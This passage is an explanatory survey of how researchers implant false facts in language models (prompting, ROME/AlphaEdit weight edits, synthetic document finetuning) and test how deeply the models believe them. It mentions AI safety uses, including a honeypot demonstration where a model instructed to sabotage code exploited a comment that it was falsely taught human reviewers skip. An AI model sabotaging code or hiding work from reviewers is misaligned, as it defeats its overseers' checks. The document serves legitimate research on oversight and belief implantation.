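# Measuring belief depth in language models: do implanted facts change how a model reasons, or only what it says?

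## How is a false fact implanted in a language model?

Belief depth is the degree to which a fact that researchers have implanted in a language model behaves like knowledge the model acquired in ordinary training. The implanted fact is usually false. For example, researchers might alter a model so that it gives 450°F as the oven temperature for a cake, where ordinary recipes give 350°F. They would then test whether the model only repeats the new number when asked for it, or also writes it into a recipe page, allows for hotter ovens when estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance, and keeps to it when someone objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) named the idea and introduced a set of tests for it in *Believe It or Not*, and several later studies have reused their methods.

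A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions are determined by its weights, billions of numbers that the network applies to its input. In pretraining, a developer feeds the network a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The weights come to encode the oven temperature for a cake, for example, because many recipes contain it, without anyone entering it directly. The text ends at some date, called the knowledge cutoff, and pretraining gives the model no information about later events.

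Finetuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller body of text chosen for a purpose. Developers finetune a pretrained network to turn it into an assistant, and researchers can finetune that assistant again to make a specific change. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many researchers freeze the original weights and train a small correction alongside them, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The adapted model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a matrix of 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which holds about 67 million numbers, a correction of rank 64, the size that Slocum and colleagues used, holds about one million.

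A prompt is the text a model receives before it replies, and using one involves no training. The opening part, called the system prompt, usually holds standing instructions from whoever runs the service.

The cake example comes from *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It appeared in April 2025, six months before the work of Slocum and colleagues, and the two teams share members. Besides using the wrong oven temperature, professional bakers in the false version use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and they add olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter. The reference fact, meaning the true claim that researchers want to displace, is that cakes are baked at 350°F with butter at room temperature.

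Wang and colleagues gave four AI safety reasons for implanting false facts. First, a team may want a test model with a particular belief about itself or its situation, to study how a misaligned model would behave. Second, it may want to replace a model's knowledge of dangerous procedures with harmless errors. Third, it may want to set up a honeypot. In one demonstration, the researchers implanted the claim that human reviewers skip any code beneath an "ignore the below code" comment, and a model instructed to sabotage code then sometimes used the comment. Fourth, a misaligned model may be easier to catch if it is wrong about how its operators monitor it. In later work the aim is often evaluation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment in which two copies of one model learn opposite things about what their grader prefers, so that any difference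 in behaviour shows how much the model is trying to please the grader. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, give the example of making a model believe that an evaluation is real use. For most of these purposes, an implanted fact would be of little use if the model stopped believing it as soon as it mattered.

### Prompting

The method that takes the least compute is to put the false fact in the system prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. A bare assertion would be a weak baseline, so Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible. They compared all 20 on a single test, which shows the model a description of a world where the implanted fact is true and a description of the real world, then asks which is more likely to be true. They used the prompt that most often led the model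 to choose the implanted fact as the prompting baseline in every other comparison.

They also tried two alternatives. The first was to paste the description of the false world into the system prompt. The second was to follow that description with 20 invented exchanges between a user and an assistant. The assistant affirmed the false fact in eight of them and answered unrelated questions correctly in the other twelve, so that the model would not conclude that it should get everything wrong. The researchers ranked the best of the 20 persuasive prompts first, the invented exchanges second and the pasted description last.

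A prompt acts only while it is there. Take it away and the model answers 350°F again, since nothing in its weights has changed.

### Mechanistic editing

The second method changes one stored association by calculating an edit to the model's weights, without a training corpus. It relies on a hypothesis about where a model stores facts, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They first ran the model on statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise over the subject's name, which usually makes the model answer incorrectly. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal state at a time to its clean value, to see which states brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 facts, the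 noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in the fifteenth layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect there ran through the layer's feed-forward block, a pair of weight matrices that processes each token separately.

Meng and colleagues treated the second of those two matrices, W, as a store of keys and values. W multiplies a vector k, which encodes the subject, to produce a vector v = Wk, which encodes the information retrieved about that subject. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes W in three steps so that the model gives Paris as the location of the Space Needle.

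1. Find the key. Run the model on "Space Needle" behind a set of short random prefixes (they used 50) and average the vector that reaches the matrix at the last token of the name.
2. Find the value. Search for an output vector v that makes "Paris" the likely completion when it replaces the original output at that point. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the building stays a building.
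3. Write the pair into the matrix by replacing W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying both sides by k cancels the fraction and leaves W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the subject now retrieves Paris. The factor C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that other keys use heavily, which limits the damage to other facts.

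One such edit disturbs little, but the damage from many edits adds up. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, writes many associations at once by looking for the change that minimises the sum of the errors on the new associations and on the old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) argues that in practice this sacrifices old knowledge to fit the new facts, so that after a long series of edits the model forgets things and finally stops producing coherent sentences. The AlphaEdit method instead confines the change to directions that the old knowledge does not use. If the matrix K₀ collects the keys of knowledge worth keeping, the method computes a projection P with PK₀ = 0 and applies the change Δ to the weights W only in the form ΔP. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the old keys retrieve exactly what they did before. The guarantee is a little weaker in practice, because hardly any direction in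 a real model is wholly unused, and the method has to accept directions that K₀ uses very little. After 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 out of 100 on the edited statements themselves, while MEMIT scored 65.7.

Slocum and colleagues chose AlphaEdit to represent the whole family. The method expects a subject, an old object and a new object, as in "the optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F → 450F", but their implanted facts are stories of several paragraphs. They therefore split each story into single-sentence claims, one for every clause, and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite each claim in the required form. Many claims did not fit it well. For example, in one story Kansas voters pass an amendment on abortion in 2022, but the edit "the amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't specify which amendment. Adding the state, year and topic creates a different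 problem, because the vector at the subject's last token also carries information from every word before it, and the edit then ties the new object to all of those words together. Making many differently worded edits for each claim did not consistently help. It seems fair to make some allowance for AlphaEdit's results, since its designers, like ROME's, built it to edit single associations rather than to implant a connected narrative.

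### Synthetic document finetuning

The third method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), imitates how a model first learns facts. Researchers have another language model write thousands of documents that presuppose the false fact, then train the target model on them as if they were more pretraining text. Wang and colleagues described the pipeline and ran the first systematic evaluations of it, building on document generators from earlier Anthropic research.

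The process begins with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the implanted fact is true. Slocum and colleagues print one in full for the claim that stock traders are unconsciously drawn to prices in Fibonacci ratios. It describes the effect's discovery by a Dr. Elena Marconi in 2018, an analysis of 14 million retail trades, brain scans that explain the mechanism, and a Swiss hedge fund that profits from it. The detail makes the claim more believable and settles questions that the claim alone leaves open. For example, a single sentence stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't specify whether the year would have a different length or something else would keep it the same, so documents written from that sentence could contradict one another. Each implanted fact also has a matching universe context for its reference fact, which the researchers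 need later for testing.

From the universe context the pipeline of Wang and colleagues goes on as follows.

1. A language model condenses the context into key facts.
2. For each key fact it brainstorms types of document in which the fact might naturally turn up, such as textbooks, news articles or academic papers.
3. It expands each type into specific ideas for documents.
4. It writes several documents for each idea.
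5. It criticises and rewrites each document, to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the last step, revising the drafts, strengthened belief substantially. They corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it and revision removed the contradictions. After the bug was fixed, revision still strengthened belief, but modestly.

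Slocum and colleagues' standard corpus for one implanted fact has 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote most of them, at a cost of roughly $80 per fact. The researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document. The training objective excludes the tag, so the model reads it but does not learn to produce it. Both measures are meant to reduce salience, the tendency of a finetuned model to bring up the implanted fact where it is irrelevant. With the tag, the model can learn that text about baking cakes at 450°F follows the tag, rather than that it may follow anything. The researchers train a rank-64 adapter for one pass over the mixture.

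In this procedure, the model learns to predict documents and never sees an assistant tell a user that cakes bake at 450°F. The tests then question it as a chat assistant, so any effect they find has carried over from documents to conversations, a rather different kind of text. The exception is OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, which Slocum and colleagues could not train on plain documents, so they generated conversations that reinforce the fact instead.

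The recipe has changed little since. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditors, uses the same document generator, with a universe context, about ten key facts and 40,000 documents for each behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a run with about 56,000 much longer documents, about 200 million tokens in total, but with the same adapter rank, masked tag and equal share of ordinary text. Synthetic documents can also be used without implanting a falsehood. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train models on documents that discuss the models' own Model Spec, the written account of how they should behave, before the finetuning that teaches the behaviour.

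With SDF, every new set of facts needs its own corpus and its own training run. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by combining SDF with prompting. They trained one model on documents about thousands of different false facts, and put each document's fact before it in a marked slot of the prompt. They hoped the model would then treat any new fact in that slot as something it knew.

### Which facts, and in which model

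Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 false facts into four plausibility categories, based on a rough judgement of how hard each would be to implant. A model has nothing to unlearn if the false fact is about an event it has no information on, but a false version of the inverse square law of gravity contradicts a law that appears throughout its pretraining text.

| Category | What stands against the fact | Example | Facts |
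|---|---|---|---|
| Post-cutoff event | Nothing in the training text, which ends earlier | Syria's Assad regime swiftly crushed the uprising of December 2024 | 5 |
| Pre-cutoff event | Reports of the real event, but no general knowledge | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion-rights protections in August 2022 | 5 |
| Subtle falsehood | Technical knowledge, once someone looks closely | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and turns it into crystals that seal its cracks | 5 |
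| Egregious falsehood | Basic scientific, historical or everyday knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance | 9 |

Wang and colleagues had worked with three of these categories and four facts in each; the later study added the subtle falsehoods. The cake story counts as egregious. An oven set 100 degrees too high may not seem to justify that label, but the frozen butter and the vinegar help to explain it. The same category includes claims that honeybees break the sound barrier, that Western intelligence services invented the Berlin Wall, and that the answer to 2 + 2 depends on where one does the sum. These facts vary so widely that an average over the category can hide large differences between them.

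Slocum and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant model from Meta with 70 billion weights, unless a test required something else. Editing a model or inspecting its internals requires access to its weights, and Llama's are public. They usually implanted one fact per model, so each SDF result for a category is an average over several separately trained models. Every test compares four versions: the original model, the same model with the persuasive system prompt, the edited model and the SDF model. To study the effect of size, they implanted six false facts in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion weights. To test whether long reasoning undoes an implanted fact, they used Qwen3-32B, which is built to reason at length before it answers. For one examination of internal activations, they saved computation by implanting 20 false and 20 true facts in a single small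 model, Llama 3.1 8B.

### Counting an answer as belief

The basic measure throughout is the implanted belief rate, the share of responses that side with the implanted fact. Since most of the tests ask for free text, something has to read the answers, and researchers give that job to a second language model, the judge. In the main tests of Slocum and colleagues the judge is Claude 4 Sonnet. It receives the two universe contexts, the question and the model's response, and decides whether the response fits the implanted fact, fits the reference fact or is too ambiguous to tell. Ambiguous responses drop out. If I is the number of responses on the side of the implanted fact and R the number on the side of the reference fact, the rate is

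I / (I + R)

Suppose a model answers 40 questions about cakes, and the judge assigns 24 answers to 450°F (the implanted fact), 6 to 350°F and 10 to neither. The implanted belief rate leaves out the last 10, so it is 24 out of 30, or 80%, although only 60% of all the answers matched the implanted fact. The judge's instructions also differ from test to test, and some are stricter about what counts as ambiguous.

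Wang and colleagues devised the first tests of this kind and generated them automatically from each pair of universe contexts. Two are multiple choice. One asks about details of the false story, and the other asks the model to choose between the implanted fact and the reference fact. The third asks an open question, and a judge grades the answer. The fourth and hardest shows the model both universe contexts and asks which is more likely to be true. Slocum and colleagues later used this test to choose their best system prompt. Working mainly with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Wang and colleagues found that SDF moved the answers towards the implanted fact in every category, but that its effect on the fourth test shrank as the facts became less plausible.

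Other studies count cases differently, so a rate of 60% in one study may not be equivalent to 60% in another. When Slocum and colleagues examine activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes while it processes text, they use a simple classifier instead of the judge. They count a case only if the classifier marks the implanted statement as true and the reference statement as false. Sutradhar and Roger count a response only if it acts on the fact and never mentions the prompt as its source.

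The original model's score also matters, especially for post-cutoff events. The researchers chose newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, and in the false version the surprising thing often did not happen. A model with no information about the event picks that version as more plausible, even before the false fact is implanted. The original model also declined to answer about half of the open questions about these events because they fell after its cutoff, compared with about a fifth for the SDF model. The published rates cover only the questions each model answered.

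## What would it mean for a language model to believe a fact?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as taking it to be true. This doesn't require conscious thought. People believe they have heads, for example, though they rarely think about it. Philosophers disagree about what a person, or anything else, must be like to have a belief. Slocum and colleagues drew on several rival accounts when they designed their tests, which helps explain why the tests measure such different things.

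### Belief as predictability

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argues that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance is a believer in the full sense. Taking this stance means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. People can also predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, or by assuming that it works as designed, which is how they know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. For predicting people and chess computers, the intentional stance is usually more practical. On Dennett's view, a thing believes a particular claim if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that belief.

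Attributing a belief to something must add predictive power, or everything would count as a believer. Dennett's example is a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone knew that already. The same requirement applies to implanted facts. Suppose a model answers 450°F to the one question its editors changed and 350°F to everything else. Calling this a belief predicts only an answer the editors already had. If the model also writes 450°F into oven software and allows for ovens that wear out sooner, attributing the belief is useful because it predicts behaviour that nobody trained directly.

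On this account, we attribute to an agent by default the truths that matter to it and that it has had a chance to learn. A false belief needs more explanation, in the form of a special history that itself consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone might believe a falsehood because he correctly believes that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever. SDF documents are somewhat like Jones's testimony, since their apparently competent authors take 450°F for granted.

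Dennett applied the intentional stance to people, animals and simple machines. Eleni Angelou's *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (2024), which Slocum and colleagues cite, argues that the stance is also the best available tool for explaining what language models do, and that researchers already use its vocabulary without a theory to justify it.

### Belief as a cluster of tendencies

A second account identifies belief with a set of dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief will tend to say so when asked, go to the fridge when they want a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, conclude that the fridge isn't empty, and feel surprised if they find it empty. Schwitzgebel calls this cluster the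 dispositional stereotype for the belief. A person has the belief to the extent that they match the stereotype, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. A model's tendency to state that cakes bake at 450°F would therefore be only one of the many dispositions that make up that belief.

Some failures to match the stereotype for a belief don't count against having that belief. If Joe tells a guest that there is no beer because he doesn't want to share it, he still believes there is some. Schwitzgebel treats this as an excused deviation, because Joe would match the stereotype in other circumstances. Similarly, if a model refuses to discuss baking because its system prompt restricts it to tax advice, the refusal is not evidence that it lacks a belief about ovens.

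Other failures leave a person between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, a student who sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when speaking of a man. She is sure of the rule in one setting and speaks as if it were false in another, so a single confidence level, such as 60%, wouldn't describe her state. One of Slocum and colleagues' models behaves similarly. It uses the implanted inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identifies the law as false when asked to criticise a text that contains it. On Schwitzgebel's account, once someone has described which dispositions are present and which are missing, there is no further fact about what Ellen really believes. The same presumably applies to the model.

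The account only partly applies to language models. Schwitzgebel developed it for human beings and made conscious experience central to it, such as the feeling of surprise at the empty fridge. Tests of belief depth can measure what a model writes and infers, but they can't establish whether it feels anything. A model without experiences could match a human stereotype only partially, however well it did on the tests.

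### Belief as an internal state

Most philosophers of mind hold instead that a belief is something inside the believer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, representationalists think that a person believes a claim when they have an internal representation of it that plays the right role. The representation must be available for drawing conclusions and working out how to get what the person wants.

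Representationalists disagree about what form these representations take. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that they are sentences in an internal language, while others compare them to maps. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from every other place at once, but rewriting the sentence "the peak is 15 km north of the river" leaves every other sentence as it was, and the consequences must be inferred one by one. If a language model's knowledge is more like a list of sentences, an edit to one stored association could easily leave related claims unchanged.

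Representationalists also have an answer to cases like Ellen's. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another, and that different situations call up different fragments. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who believed that Nassau Street and the railroad were parallel, but also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. Similarly, the gravity model might store both laws and retrieve one for calculations and the other for criticism. Schwitzgebel would consider the question settled once the pattern of behaviour was clear, but on the representational view it is still worth looking inside the model to find out what it has stored.

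### Standards for an internal belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives practical reasons for examining a language model's internals to find out what it believes. An economist can find out what people believe by offering them bets, or by paying them more for more accurate forecasts, so that honesty is in their interest. A language model can't receive the money and may not want it, and nearly all its behaviour is text. However, researchers can read and alter every number it computes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a pattern in the model's activations that marks statements as true or false. A simple classifier, called a truth probe, could read this pattern. They propose four standards for calling such a pattern belief-like.

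- **Accuracy.** The verdicts that researchers read from the pattern should mostly be correct on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. The reason for attributing beliefs to a model is partly to explain why it performs so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that.
- **Coherence.** A statement and its paraphrase should get the same verdict, and a statement and its negation should get opposite ones. The pattern should also cover combinations, so that a method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" works for the two joined by "and".
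- **Uniformity.** One way of reading the pattern should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Otherwise researchers couldn't use it to find out what a model believes about a subject they hadn't already studied.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the pattern when it produces text. Researchers can check this by intervening. If they push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should start to give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

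None of these is enough alone. Well-established facts share properties besides truth, such as being easy to verify online, so a probe could score well on them by detecting one of those properties instead. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it can't be both even and odd. However, a pattern that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be fairly coherent. Use is the hardest to test because a model's output depends on many things besides its beliefs, including whether it is trying to inform or deceive, and true beliefs are equally useful for both.

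All four standards are matters of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model meets them well enough, and think that talking about models' beliefs would be much less helpful if none did.

Accuracy needs some adjustment as a standard for implanted facts, since a successful implant makes the model wrong about that fact. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest showing that a method works on true beliefs before using it to find false ones. Slocum and colleagues do this by training truth probes on ordinary statements known to be true or false, then applying them to the implanted fact.

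In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods for matching internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile by themselves, and that researchers should ground them in behaviour. Dennett took a similar view of representations in general. He argued that an internal feature can be a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of something that the intentional stance already predicts.

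### What should change when a belief changes?

An account of what belief is doesn't determine what a model should conclude from a new belief. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out that editing a model's knowledge is a form of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on a solution. The paper lists twelve open problems, several of which concern what the correct result of an edit would be.

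An implanted fact doesn't always determine what else would be true, so some of the model's answers can't be marked right or wrong. If someone edits a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, the edit doesn't settle whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else. The problem is worst for egregious falsehoods, because nobody can list all their consequences. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it's unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

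The right conclusion also depends on what else the model believes. In the test where a model estimates what a bakery spends on maintaining its ovens, a model might fully accept the 450°F figure but also believe that temperature has no effect on how long an oven lasts. It would then be right to leave its estimate unchanged. To the person marking the test, this would look just like a failure to apply the fact. Hase and colleagues recommend checking the relevant background beliefs, and knew of no earlier model-editing research that had done so.

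Another problem is that edits insert facts without context. An edit that changes the Space Needle's location to London includes no source, evidence or explanation of how the tower got there. A person who heard the same claim from a stranger would have good reason to doubt it.

Universe contexts help with some of these problems, because the judge can compare a response with two described worlds instead of working out what the fact implies in general. But a few paragraphs can't cover everything. When a test question is about something they leave out, whoever writes or marks the question must still decide what the implanted fact implies.

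Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs that anyone could edit. A model might be more like a database than an agent, with no aim of keeping its contents consistent. Even if it has beliefs, it may never have learned to revise them, since its training text is fixed and predicting that text doesn't require it to take in new information over time. A few steps of training on a new answer might then have little to do with revising a belief. However, Hase and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models sometimes learned more from data that had proved informative, which suggests at least some ability to weigh sources.

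A model can express 80% confidence in an answer by assigning it a probability of 80% or by writing that it is 80% sure. Editing the model might change one without changing the other. The implanted belief rate measures neither. A model that scores 80% may have stated the implanted 450°F without hesitation in 80% of its clear answers and 350°F just as firmly in the rest.

### Three measurable properties

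Slocum and colleagues measure three properties, using the model's ordinary knowledge as the standard of comparison. They don't try to settle what belief is.

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the fact in relevant tasks and reasoning, including where the connection is indirect.
- **Robustness:** whether the fact withstands the model's own scrutiny and challenges from others.
- **Internal representations:** whether the model's activations for the implanted fact resemble its activations for true statements.

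Generality has the broadest philosophical support. Dennett requires a belief to predict behaviour across many situations. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes include acting on a belief and drawing conclusions from it, and representationalists require the stored claim to be available for reasoning.

Robustness fits the dispositional account best. Schwitzgebel quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom believing that the ice is thin includes objecting when someone denies it. The other accounts give less guidance. Herrmann and Levinstein raise the possibility that some beliefs should remain stable as a model receives new information within a conversation, but leave the question open. Robustness is also desirable only up to a point, because a rational believer gives up a belief when the evidence against it is good enough. A model that stuck to 450°F whatever the evidence would be stubborn, but it wouldn't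 thereby have a deeper belief than a person who checks a few cookbooks and changes their mind.

The case for examining internal representations comes from representationalism and from Herrmann and Levinstein. Slocum and colleagues explain that a model might learn to act as if a statement were true without believing it, and that its activations might then show the difference. Their probes are trained on general knowledge and then classify statements about unfamiliar subjects, so the results bear on accuracy and, to some extent, uniformity. They don't establish use, because a probe reads activations without changing them. It can show that a model represents 450°F as true, but not that this representation affects what the model writes. Slocum and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe that can tell implanted facts from ordinary ones may be detecting some trace of the training documents rather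 than disbelief.

Comparing implanted facts with the model's ordinary knowledge makes these tests easier to interpret, because no model or person would meet a standard of perfect consistency. When an edit fails to spread to related claims, Hase and colleagues see three possible causes. The editing method may be at fault, the model may be bad at keeping any of its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating the people who wrote its training text. If ordinary facts spread no better in the same model, the editing method probably isn't the cause.

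Slocum and colleagues' probes compare implanted facts with true statements, but in their debate test a second model argues only against the implanted fact. This measures how well an SDF model defends 450°F, but not how well the original model would defend 350°F if a second model argued against it just as hard. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether a model that gives in halfway through has a shallow belief or is as resistant as a model normally is when defending a fact.

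### Objections

Some critics doubt that belief in a language model is a single thing that can be measured. The LessWrong post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have no crisp beliefs that researchers could check, only a collection of belief-like tendencies. A footnote adds that humans are obviously like this too. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008) supports the point about humans by discussing people who sincerely affirm that all races are intellectually equal but often act as though they were not.

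That reply is limited. Schwitzgebel also observes that attributing beliefs is useful because people who match part of a stereotype usually match the rest, and that it would have little point if cases like Ellen's were the norm. Whether the tendencies usually go together in language models is an empirical question. If they don't, an average over the tests would not describe any model's behaviour very well, and it would be better to report each result separately.

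Another objection is that the belief may belong to a character the model is playing. Pretraining text comes from millions of authors who disagree with one another, and a model that predicts all of them has to represent what each one thinks. On this view, which Hase and colleagues discuss, the model simulates agents and has no beliefs of its own. An edit might then change what one character says without affecting the others. Role-play can easily be mistaken for belief. In the same LessWrong post, a Llama model instructed to pretend that a false fact was true scored 100% on all four of Wang and colleagues' basic tests.

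The post considers the reply that a pregnancy test is still a good test even though adding hormones to the sample can fool it. Similarly, models usually answer direct questions honestly, so the tests should work when nobody has asked them to pretend. This seems right for an unmodified model, but less reassuring for one that researchers have altered to make it assert something false, because the alteration might work as an instruction to pretend.

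Hase and colleagues partly answer the broader worry about simulation by noting that, after pretraining, developers train assistants to give truthful and consistent answers. This pushes assistants towards a single view of the world, though nobody knows how far. For many practical purposes, the assistant's beliefs may also be the ones that matter, whether or not it is a character. If the assistant writes the code and answers the users, a false fact that it believes in every conversation will have much the same effects as one that the underlying model believes. The difference matters when a new prompt could bring out another character that doesn't share the belief.

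In a comment on Angelou's post about the intentional stance, a reader points out that people describe both thermostats and humans as "wanting" a room to be warm, but don't expect a thermostat to make long-term plans. Because the word implies different behaviour in each case, applying it to language models predicts little until someone specifies which behaviour it covers. The same could be said of "believes". Belief depth largely avoids this problem because "genuine knowledge" here just means what the model learned in ordinary training. One could delete "genuine" from the definition and run exactly the same tests. A representationalist would still want to know whether the right internal state caused the results, which would take further experiments to establish.

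### What a graded notion can claim

Depth has several dimensions. Researchers can say that one method implants a fact more deeply than another if it does better on all of generality, robustness and internal representation. If it does better on one and worse on another, the ranking depends on how the dimensions are weighted, and the philosophical accounts of belief imply different weights. Suppose a model acted on 450°F in every task and defended it in every debate, while its activations marked the claim as false. Dennett and Schwitzgebel would have good grounds for saying that the model had the belief, or most of what the belief involves, but a representationalist could say that it was only behaving as if it believed the claim.

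Measuring belief depth doesn't require a view on whether language models have minds. What a model learned about cakes in pretraining may never have been a belief in the human sense. If it wasn't, then the implanted fact that cakes should be baked at 450°F isn't one either, even if the model uses it in exactly the same way, but we can still compare the two. A team setting a honeypot needs to know whether the model will act on the false fact when it matters, and a measure of depth can help them find out.

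## Why is a changed answer not enough?

The easiest way to check whether a model has adopted an implanted fact is to ask about it. Slocum and colleagues use three question formats, all from earlier tests by Wang and colleagues.

An open-ended question asks for a prose answer. One question about the Kansas story asks whether the abortion amendment of August 2022 passed or failed. In reality, 59% of voters rejected it. The question isn't very open, since it names both outcomes, but the model still has to supply the details. If those details match neither universe context, the judge is instructed to mark the reply as ambiguous.

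A two-option multiple-choice question makes the model choose between the implanted fact and the reference fact. One item is "What is the equation for gravitational attraction?", with the inverse square law as option A and the inverse cube law as option B. The model replies with a single letter. A model that guessed would choose the implanted fact about half the time, so a score of 50% is not evidence of belief.

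In context comparison, the model reads both universe contexts and picks the more likely one. In the Kansas case, voters approve the amendment by 52% to 48% in one context and reject it in the other.

Slocum and colleagues found that the first two formats gave similar results, while context comparison was harder. For egregious falsehoods, neither the models with a persuasive system prompt nor the SDF models chose the implanted fact at a high rate when shown both accounts. So even among direct questions, the apparent strength of a belief depends partly on the format of the question.

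### How early editing work scored success

Research on knowledge editing has also relied mainly on direct answers. It usually treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, gives the example of changing Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. Three scores then measure whether the edit worked.

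1. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one on the original prompt, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".
2. The paraphrase score, also called generalization, applies the same comparison to reworded prompts, such as a question about what sport Jordan plays professionally.
3. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as Kobe Bryant, for which the old object still has the higher probability. It falls if the model starts saying "baseball" about everyone.

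The MEMIT paper describes a higher probability for the new answer as success only "at a superficial level", so it also uses the other scores. In the earlier ROME paper, Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 7,500 false facts and combined the three scores in a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low.

| Version of GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
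| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Finetuned on the new statement, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Edited with ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Efficacy alone is a poor guide because the finetuned model passes almost every test on the original wording but fails about half of those on other wordings. For example, after finetuning changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as developing vaccines in one continuation and as the discoverer of radium in another.

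ROME does much better, but the scoring is lenient. If an edit raised the probability of "baseball" to 2% and lowered that of "basketball" to 1%, it would count as a success, even though the model would nearly always say something else. ROME's edits were far stronger than that on the original prompts, where the new object's probability was on average 97.9 percentage points higher than the old one's. On paraphrases the average gap fell to 62.7 points, a large drop that hardly shows in the paraphrase score of 96.4. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) still defines all three scores by comparing the probabilities of the old and new objects.

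Test prompts can also be too similar to the prompts used to make the edit. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) points out that editing studies often use identical prompts for both. When it tested editing methods on realistic question answering instead, every method did significantly worse on every dataset, including those on which earlier studies had reported success.

None of the three scores tests what follows from the new fact, or even the same fact stated in reverse. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, even though nobody could believe one and doubt the other.

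### Edits that ignore the word "not"

An edit can score well on all of this if the subject's name simply triggers the new object. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested for this with negation. In their main example, an edit changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it gives the same completion for "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

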